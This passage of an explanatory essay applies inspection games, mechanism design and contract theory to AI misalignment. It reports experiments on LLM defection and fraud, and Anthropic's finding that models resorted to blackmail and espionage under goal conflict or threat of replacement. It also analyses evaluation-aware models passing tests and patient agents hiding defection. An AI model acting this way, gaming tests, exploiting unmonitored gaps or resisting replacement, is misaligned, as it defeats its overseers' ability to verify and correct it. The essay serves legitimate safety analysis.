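In Malenfant's controlled game, the model can work out its best choice from the payoffs alone, but in an inspection game it also has to predict the other player. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play 150 rounds of an inspection game as an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk. A computer program played the employer, who chooses whether to inspect, and adapted to the employee's earlier choices. In some runs, the researchers asked the model to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

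| Player | Rounds worked | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 34% | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 47% | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek | 1% | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 40% | 0.50 |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek shirked in nearly every round and earned about a third less than the human players. They behaved like the reviewer that defects at a fixed rate however often the company inspects, so the c/D formula wouldn't apply to them. GPT-5 did about as well as the humans. Its choices best fitted a model of play in which the employee considers how its own behaviour will affect the employer's.

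GPT-4.1 worked almost ten times as often when it was asked to make a prediction first, even though the payoffs were the same. The 5% figure is therefore specific to one set of instructions. Those instructions also offered "shirk" as a legitimate move, so the figure is a poor guide to how often GPT-4.1 would neglect real work.

The difference between reading a payoff and predicting another player may also explain some conflicting results on penalties. In *Law in Silico* (2025), language models played citizens, and simulated crime fell to zero once they were told to expect serious consequences. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), models chose how much to contribute to a common fund and could be penalized by other players. Allowing punishment raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens when people played this game, but lowered them by between 0.25 and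 2.32 tokens when models did, possibly because those models, like GPT-4.1, didn't predict how others would respond to them. The *Law in Silico* result is weak evidence of deterrence, since models playing citizens may simply be imitating people's fear of prison.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) contrasts deterrence with theories in which people obey rules because they accept an authority as legitimate or because of social norms. It cites a study by Gneezy and Rustichini of daycare centres that began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, because they treated the fine as a price. If a language model has picked up similar attitudes from human writing, telling it about a small penalty could conceivably make defection more likely.

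Penalties can also work through training, without the model reasoning about them. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an inspection game between a solver, which answers questions, and an auditor, which decides whether to check the answers. Training adjusts both. If false alarms cost the auditor nothing, the solver's equilibrium rate of misbehaviour is the cost of an audit divided by the auditor's reward for catching misbehaviour. With a cost of 1 and a reward of 50, this is 2%, the same rate that c/D gave for the code reviewer.

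But Agarwal and colleagues find that training doesn't generally bring the two systems to this equilibrium. When the solver behaves well, the auditor learns to check less, and the solver can then learn to misbehave again. The researchers therefore adjust the rewards throughout training, and they report up to 52% fewer hallucinations (confident wrong answers) on programming tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. Hallucinations are closer to accidents than to defection, but the analysis is still a reason to doubt that a developer who kept retraining a code reviewer would end up at the 2% equilibrium.

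### Cheating a customer who can't check

Sellers of repairs or medical treatment often know better than their customers what the customers need. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated such markets with copies of GPT-5.1 as both sellers and customers. Each customer has a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the sellers can tell which. A big treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, while a small one costs 2 and solves only the small problem. A dishonest seller can give too little treatment, give too much, or charge for a big treatment after giving a small one.

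Erlei and Meub ran 600 one-round markets, varying the rules and the sellers' instructions. Where the rules allowed it, sellers told to maximise their own payoff and sellers with no stated objective always planned to give the small treatment and charge for the big one. Sellers told to care only about fairness, or about the total payoff of both sides, planned almost no fraud apart from some unnecessary treatment.

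Because the researchers assigned the objectives, this experiment comes close to measuring P(defection | o, s), the probability that an agent with a known objective defects in a given situation. This probability was about 100% for the selfish objective and close to zero for the others. The experiment provides much less evidence about which objective GPT-5.1 has by default, because even the sellers with no stated objective were told to pretend to be a participant, stay in character and find a strategy, and were reminded that they had no legal duty to solve the customer's problem.

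Game theory correctly predicted the fraud, but not the prices or whether customers would buy. In theory, competition should push the price of the big treatment down to 3, low enough for customers to buy even though they expect to be cheated. Instead, the selfish sellers charged 7 on average, those with no stated objective charged 8, and the customers stayed away. When a liability rule forced sellers to solve every problem, all the customers bought. The sellers still overcharged them, but by limiting what sellers could do, the rule prevented the worst fraud whatever the seller's objective.

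In markets that lasted 16 rounds, a seller could have built a reputation by behaving well early on. The selfish sellers instead planned to under-treat customers with big problems almost every time, even when customers could recognise them in later rounds. Sellers with no stated objective planned this about 6 percentage points less often when customers could recognise them. Their rate also rose by about 0.4 percentage points per round, which weakly resembles building trust early and exploiting it later.

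Customers gave sellers little reason to stop cheating, because they kept buying from sellers who had cheated them as long as prices were low. When the sellers were selfish, customers earned less if they could tell sellers apart. The four customers together earned $55 over the 16 rounds when they could and $160 when they couldn't. They would have earned about $102 by never buying anything. When the sellers had no stated objective, customers earned more if they could tell sellers apart, with $184 compared with $103 when they couldn't.

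### Goal conflicts and threats of replacement

None of these games threatened the model itself. In a 2025 study of what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, Lynch and colleagues placed models in simulated settings where their goals conflicted with the principal's or they learnt they were about to be replaced. According to *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, the study showed that misbehaviour could be avoided only when there was neither a goal conflict nor a threat of replacement.

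*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints a version of Anthropic's account as material for its own research. In that version, systems from every major developer tested showed at least some willingness to do harmful things such as blackmail and corporate espionage. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

Both triggers are consistent with the models of waiting and defecting, since a goal conflict gives the agent something to gain by defecting and a threat of replacement gives it less reason to wait. This is only weak evidence for the models, though, because the researchers built the scenarios to bring out this behaviour. How often a model defects in such a scenario also does not show how often the scenario would arise in practice.

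### From a rate to a probability

Suppose a model defects in 40% of runs of a scenario like these and, when used as a code reviewer, meets a comparable situation once in 10,000 reviews. The probability of defection from this cause is then 0.004% per review. Experimenters can easily measure the 40% by running the scenario many times, but the one in 10,000 is mostly guesswork. Testing the model on ordinary reviews won't establish that frequency either, because a random sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of including even one such situation.

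If a system never defects in n independent trials, the usual 95% upper bound on its rate of defection is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the rate | Defections this allows in 10,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
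| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The bound applies to real use only if real use resembles the trials, and Malenfant's results show that a small difference in payoffs can invalidate it. GPT-5.6 Sol helped its partner in none of the 405 decisions where helping would have lost it 0.05, which gives an upper bound of about 0.7% on how often it helps. When it stood to gain 0.05, it helped every time. Similarly, an agent could pass all of a company's tests because they offered slightly too little to make defection worthwhile, yet defect every time the reward for defecting was a little higher.

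The trials also have to be independent. Sohail and colleagues ran 50 copies of DeepSeek for 150 rounds each, or 7,500 choices, without asking for predictions. The copies hardly differed and changed their choice between rounds only 0.4% of the time, so the 7,500 choices are closer to a single observation, much like the 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Suppose a company's 300 trials consist of 10 scenarios run 30 times each. If the system always does the same thing in a given scenario, the company has only 10 observations, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%.

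Evaluation awareness weakens the bound too. If a misaligned system recognises 240 of the 300 trials as tests and behaves well in all of them, only the other 60 count, and the bound rises to about 5%. If it recognises every trial, or defects only in response to a cue that appears in real work but not in the trials, the trials give no useful bound.

Researchers can look for this by sorting runs according to whether the model says in its reasoning that it is being tested. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a model takes 80% of runs to be tests and defects in 5% of those, but defects in 50% of the runs it takes to be real. Its overall defection rate is 14%, but the 50% rate is probably a better guide to real use. This comparison still isn't a proper experiment, because a detail that makes the model suspicious might also change its incentive to defect, and a model can suspect a test without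 saying so.

The instructions in Erlei and Meub's markets told the models outright that they were in an experiment, which could bias the results in either direction. A misaligned model might behave better than usual because it is being watched, while an aligned one might cheat freely because no real customer will suffer. The near-universal fraud by the selfish sellers could therefore be role-play.

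Finally, a bound on the defection rate is not an estimate of m. The table shows how 300 trials without a defection change the probability of misalignment for different starting estimates. The misaligned agents are the same mix as before, half careless and half patient, except that the careless ones defect in only 1% of trials.

| Prior (m) | Posterior after 300 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% |
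| 10% | 5.5% |
| 25% | 15% |

The trials roughly halve each estimate, so two experts who started at 1% and 25% would still disagree about as much as before. More clean trials of the same kind would hardly bring them closer. Their starting estimates come from judgement about the kinds of objectives that training produces. To settle the disagreement, they would need a kind of evidence that a patient agent can't fake by behaving well in tests.

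## Which assumptions decide the estimate?

Two experts could agree on m and still disagree widely about the probability of defection, because they also have to predict what a misaligned agent would do. In the models, that prediction depends on four assumptions: the agent has one stable objective, the principal knows what the agent stands to gain, both understand the game in the same way, and the model includes every available action. An error in just one of these assumptions can move the estimate from zero to m.

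### What the agent stands to gain

Take the inspection game again, with a penalty of 16, and suppose the company has committed to inspecting 22% of reviews. A misaligned reviewer that gains g from an undetected defection expects to get

$$0.78g - 0.22\times16 = 0.78g - 3.52$$

from defecting and 0 from an honest review. It therefore defects whenever g is above about 4.51.

| Company's assumption about the gain | Misaligned reviewers that defect | Overall, with m = 10% |
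|---|---|---|
| Exactly 4 | none | 0% |
| Exactly 6 | all | 10% |
| Anywhere from 2 to 8, equally likely | 58% | 5.8% |
| Anywhere from 2 to 5, equally likely | 16% | 1.6% |

The 58% is the share of the range from 2 to 8 that lies above 4.51. If the company used only the average gain of 5, it would wrongly predict that every misaligned reviewer defects, because 5 is above 4.51.

The 58% is also a share of reviewers, not of reviews. If each reviewer's gain stays the same, the company has a 5.8% chance of hiring a reviewer that defects, whether it needs one review or a hundred.

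The range is as much a guess as a single figure would be, but the company's decision is less sensitive to g than its estimate is. Assume, as before, that an inspection costs 1 and a shipped flaw costs 50. If the gain could be anywhere from 2 to 8, inspecting 22% of reviews costs about 2.5 per review on average, nearly all of it damage from shipped flaws. Inspecting 34% costs 0.34 and deters even a reviewer with a gain of 8. So a company that is unsure about the gain should probably inspect more.

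If the company can't commit to an inspection rate, the equilibrium defection rate is c/D. This rate doesn't depend on the agent's gain, but an error in c or D changes the estimate directly. If a shipped flaw actually costs the company 25 rather than the assumed 50, the rate is 4% rather than 2%.

### Whether both sides see the same game

Suppose the gain is 4, so that inspecting 22% of reviews should deter every misaligned reviewer. A misaligned reviewer that believes the company inspects only 10% expects 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2 from defecting, so it defects every time, and the company's prediction is wrong even though it has the payoffs right.

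Economists encountered this problem in mechanism design, the study of how to set rules so that people pursuing their own interests produce the result the designer wants. In *Robust Mechanism Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2005) argued that the field assumed too much common knowledge, meaning facts that everyone knows, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. In *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2012) add that theoretically optimal rules often depend on fine details that no real designer knows, so practitioners use simpler ones.

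Their remedy is to enlarge the set of types. Harsanyi's method already lets a type include a player's beliefs as well as its objectives. If a reviewer might have any of three objectives and any of four beliefs about inspections, the company has twelve types to plan for instead of three. Good rules should then work for all twelve, or at least not depend on the company's guess about which beliefs go with which objectives.

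This protection has a drawback. In some standard models, the principal can design payments that leave agents no rent, because each type's beliefs reveal its preferences. Bergemann and Morris report a 2004 result by Zvika Neeman that the principal can no longer do this when agents with the same beliefs can have different preferences.

In the code review, full protection would mean that honest work was the reviewer's better choice whatever it believed about inspections. No inspection rate can achieve that, because a reviewer convinced that nobody ever checks expects to gain 4 from dishonest work with no risk of a penalty. The company would have to remove the gain, for example by not letting the reviewer's approval take effect on sensitive code, and would lose much of the benefit of delegating.

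### When one game has several equilibria

The simple inspection game has only one equilibrium, so it gives one prediction, but many games have more than one equilibrium. In a signalling game, an agent that knows its own type takes an action, and the principal sees the action and responds.

Suppose a new reviewer can volunteer a list of every weakness it has noticed in the company's code. Preparing the list lowers an aligned reviewer's payoff by 1. It lowers a misaligned reviewer's payoff by 6, because the list reveals flaws that reviewer hoped to use. Wide permissions raise either type's payoff by 4, and the company will grant them if it puts the probability of misalignment below 20%. As before, m is 10%.

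In one equilibrium, the company grants wide permissions only to reviewers that volunteer a list. An aligned reviewer gets 4 − 1 = 3 by volunteering. A misaligned one would get 4 − 6 = −2, so it stays silent, which reveals that it is misaligned. In another equilibrium, the company grants wide permissions to everyone, with or without a list, because 10% is below its limit. Neither type then has a reason to volunteer a list, so both stay silent and the company can't tell them apart.

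With the same payoffs and m, a reviewer with wide permissions is certainly aligned in one equilibrium and has a 10% chance of being misaligned in the other. Game theorists sometimes rule out an equilibrium for relying on implausible beliefs about unexpected moves, but they can't do so here because a reviewer that already has wide permissions can't gain by volunteering a list, however the company interprets it. The company can choose the revealing equilibrium by announcing the stricter policy in advance and keeping to it. An outside forecaster would need to know which policy the company had adopted and whether its reviewers believed it.

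### Actions that nobody listed

Suppose the reviewer finds a third choice besides good and bad, letting a flaw through in a way that an inspection wouldn't reveal. This gains it 4 with no risk, so every misaligned reviewer does it and the overall defection rate is 10%. A company that doesn't know about the third choice still predicts a rate of zero, and its inspections keep finding nothing wrong.

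In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) models a principal who knows some of the actions an agent could take, has no idea how likely others are, and judges each contract by the worst result it might lead to. He proves that paying the agent a fixed share of output gives the best guarantee. The agent can always fall back on the known actions, so the principal knows the least the agent can earn. Because the agent earns a fixed share of output, that minimum also guarantees a minimum for the principal. If the agent gets a third of output and can be sure of 400, the principal is sure of at least 800.

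Carroll's formula also shows how much payoff the company gives up to get the guarantee. Suppose the company knows of only one productive action, which yields 100 and costs the agent 25. The table gives the company's payoff under two contracts.

| Contract | Agent can only do the known action or nothing | Worst unknown action |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 25 if output is 100 | 75 | practically 0 |
| Pay half of any output | 50 | 25 |

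Under the second contract, the known action leaves the agent with 50 − 25 = 25. The agent would switch only to an action that left it with at least 25. Because the company receives the same share of the output as the agent, it would also get at least 25. The company gives up 25 in the ordinary case for this protection.

The protection can fail when the agent has a hidden objective, because Carroll assumes that the agent cares only about its pay and the cost of its actions, and that no action has a negative cost. If an action unknown to the company produced nothing but was worth slightly more than 25 to the agent for its own sake, the agent would choose it and the company would get 0.

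He also measures output from the worst level possible. Suppose that level is a disaster costing 1,000. A normal result is then 1,100 above the worst, and the company has to pay the agent a share of the full 1,100, including the 1,000 in damage the agent didn't do. By the same formula, the best contract guarantees only that the company won't lose more than about 207, so it would do better not to hire the agent.

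Economists have extended the model in ways that suit AI systems. Walton and Carroll (2022), in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, allow the other party to have an internal organisation that the principal doesn't understand, such as a coordinator with its own reviewers, and identify conditions under which a fixed share is still best. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025) show that a principal can sometimes guarantee itself far more by picking the share at random, even without commitment. Offering the agent a menu of contracts, economists' usual screening method, doesn't improve the guarantee.

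### Networks that don't maximise anything

A trained neural network may not have a consistent objective. It might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or behave differently when someone rewords the same request. Describing it as weighing 0.78 × 4 against 0.22 × 16 could then be wrong.

Herrmann and colleagues accept that neural networks may behave like this, but defend their model as a benchmark for how a rational principal should decide. They also argue that it sets a lower limit on the difficulty of delegation. If delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment even when the agent is rational and easy to understand, delegating to an opaque and inconsistent agent can only be harder.

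The second argument seems right for delegating everything, since inconsistency gives the principal and the agent more to disagree about. But it doesn't hold for the probability of defection, where assuming consistency can make the estimate too low or too high. With 22% of reviews inspected and a gain of 4, a consistent misaligned reviewer never defects, but an inconsistent one defects on half its reviews if it overlooks the penalty half the time. With a gain of 6, a consistent reviewer always defects, but one that pursues its hidden objective only half the time defects half as often.

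Assuming that an agent consistently maximises one objective is closer to a worst case when the danger is that it will build up a good record and then exploit it. The agent has to keep the same objective for a long time to do this, and one whose goals shift from task to task would probably give itself away earlier. For deterrence, the same assumption is closer to a best case, because a penalty works best on an agent that reliably takes it into account.

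A company can allow for some inconsistency without knowing its cause. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) assumes that the agent may choose any action almost as good for it as its best one, and that it picks the one among these that is worst for the principal. With a gain of 4 and 22% of reviews inspected, defecting is 0.4 worse for the reviewer than honesty, so a reviewer that tolerates losses of 0.5 might defect every time. Inspecting 25% widens the gap to 1, for an extra cost of 0.03 per review. The wider gap deters a reviewer that is careless about small differences, but one that ignored the penalty would still defect.

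### A type that training can change

In Harsanyi's lottery, chance draws the agent's type once, before play begins, but an AI developer may retrain its system every few weeks. Suppose hidden tests lower the probability that a company's AI reviewer is misaligned from 10% to 1.5%, and each monthly update has a 1% chance of giving an aligned reviewer a hidden objective. The test results were accurate for the version tested, but after a year of updates the probability of misalignment is about 12.7%, higher than before the tests.

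Retraining reviewers that fail tests can also make misalignment harder to detect. Suppose 5% of reviewers are misaligned and careless, and another 5% are misaligned and patient. Tests catch all the careless ones, the developer retrains them, and half become aligned while the other half stay misaligned but become patient. The share of misaligned reviewers falls from 10% to 7.5%, but the share that tests can't catch rises from 5% to 7.5%. If every reviewer now passes, the developer may conclude that it has solved the problem.

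The AI researcher Paul Christiano described this kind of selection more generally in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argues that systems seeking influence would score well in training, because scoring well is a good way to get influence. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem nice then makes seeming nice their best strategy.

He doesn't claim to know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, which suggests such systems could be common. But developers improve systems gradually, so a system might already be roughly doing the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

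### Does the economics carry over to very capable AI?

Christiano's essay led to a dispute about whether economists' models are any use for understanding catastrophic risk from AI. He worried that AI would make it much easier to pursue whatever people can measure. For example, police forces might reduce reported complaints by hiding their failures, while people still felt that life was improving. He also worried that influence-seeking systems would behave well until a crisis, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, left humans unable to recover from many automated systems failing together. The influence-seeking systems would then have little reason to keep cooperating.

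The economist Robin Hanson read this as a claim about agency problems and argued, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), that losses from delegation should grow roughly in line with the value of what people delegate. If an agent that produces 100 costs its principal 10 in rents and failures, one that produces 1,000 might cost 100, and the principal still ends up far better off. Greater capability would leave people worse off only if the losses grew much faster than the benefits.

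He said he knew of nothing in the literature that supported this. Economists have found that delegation gets harder when more is hidden, when results are noisier, or when agents can coordinate more easily, but not when agents are smarter. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, who are in a sense infinitely smart, and the rents in these models are still modest. He also gave the example of a rich twelve-year-old who needs help managing a fortune, and doubted that the child would be worse off with more capable advisers to choose from.

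In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) asked Christiano whether his scenario needed very high rents. He said it didn't, because ordinary rents would gradually make AI systems rich, and people might lose influence over the future even while their own wealth grew. If people's resources rose from 100 to 150 while those of AI systems rose from 0 to 350, people would be richer but hold only 30% of the total, which would matter a great deal in a conflict.

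Christiano had already responded to Hanson's post in 2019 that he was worried about the distribution of wealth, not an agency problem. In September 2019, Hanson said in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview with the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, that this response baffled him. He had taken the agency problem to be the whole point. If the worry was distribution, he saw no reason why AI should redistribute wealth more, or more suddenly, than other large changes. Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson's original reading was reasonable given how Christiano had written the essay.

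The two sides agree that AI systems would need rents to become rich, since otherwise the gains would go to their owners. Carlier and Davidson expected rents to be higher for complex tasks that are hard to monitor and lower when many AI systems compete for the work. Such competition seems likely because software is easy to copy. But rents measure only what the agent gets out of the job. If an employee spends her wages on a gun and shoots her employer, economists wouldn't count the shooting as a rent. Principal-agent models therefore neither support nor contradict the later part of Christiano's scenario.

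More broadly, they judged that the literature doesn't transfer easily. Its results often depend on the details of one setting, and almost none of it covers a principal less capable than the agent. After searching and asking several specialists, they found only two papers that do. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that economists' questions usually call for limits on the agent's reasoning instead.

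The models also nearly always assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. The economist Daniel Garrett said it was easy to write a model in which a principal rewards an outcome without realising that the agent can achieve it by disastrous means. In his view, economists pay little attention to such models because the conclusion is so obvious, and the lack of attention doesn't mean that such failures can't happen.

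Hanson replied that people can make this kind of complaint about any theory in any field. He argued that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do, so economists would have had every reason to fix models that ignored this if those models were missing a large part of real agency problems. He also denied calling the literature strong evidence against high rents. He had said only that people who think AI is radically different should have to make the case.

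Hanson's point about infinitely smart agents is weaker than it sounds. In most of these models, the agent chooses perfectly from a short list of actions that the principal also has. A more capable AI would probably have a longer list, as the reviewer did when it found a way to let flaws through undetected. Carroll's model allows for a longer list, so economists haven't entirely neglected the problem. But it also supports Garrett's point, because the guaranteed loss of 207 came directly from assuming that the worst unknown action would cause a loss of 1,000. The model doesn't establish whether such an action exists.

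Other researchers are more optimistic about borrowing from economics. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, suggest that research on contracts with gaps offers a useful framework for alignment. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* argues that mechanism design already covers ideas that AI researchers have recently renamed, such as "deferred subversion", in which an agent delays acting against its principal. Shared concepts would help researchers use each other's results, but they don't supply values for g or m.

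### Contracts that nobody can enforce

The penalty of 16 deters a reviewer only if somebody can impose it. With a gain of 4 and 22% of reviews inspected, the reviewer stays honest only if it thinks the company is at least 89% likely to impose the penalty after catching it. If it thinks the chance is 50%, its expected penalty if caught is only 8, and the company has to inspect more than a third of reviews to deter it. If it is sure that it can escape the penalty, no inspection rate is enough.

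In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, Armstrong (2019) made this his main objection to Hanson. The child with a fortune reminded him of Edward V of England, whose protector deposed him and probably had him killed. He argued that economists find modest agency problems because they study places where strong institutions punish serious betrayal, and that nobody can count on institutions being able to punish powerful AI systems.

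Armstrong's examples of deposed child rulers show that a principal can lose everything when nobody can punish the agent, which is enough reason to treat enforcement as a separate assumption. As one reader pointed out, they don't show that capable advisers are more dangerous to weak rulers. That would require evidence that advisers deposed children more often than adults.

Carlier and Davidson thought contracts with AI systems could be enforced while the systems were about as capable as people, or if other powerful AIs did the enforcing. They also argued that if people couldn't enforce contracts with AI systems, they would soon notice and stop using them. They doubted that the prospect of future cooperation would keep AI systems honest if the systems became too powerful for the police or army to restrain, since such systems would have little to gain from working with people.

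One reader questioned whether people would stop using the systems. People might not discover the problem in time if the systems behaved well until they were strong enough to resist. They might also know and carry on, because the losses were small compared with the benefits or because their competitors hadn't stopped. In the code review example, a company that gains 5 from each automated review and loses 1 to defection would keep the reviewer even if it couldn't punish defection. That would be right while the damage stayed near 1, but a patient reviewer could keep the damage at that level until it had an opportunity to do much more.
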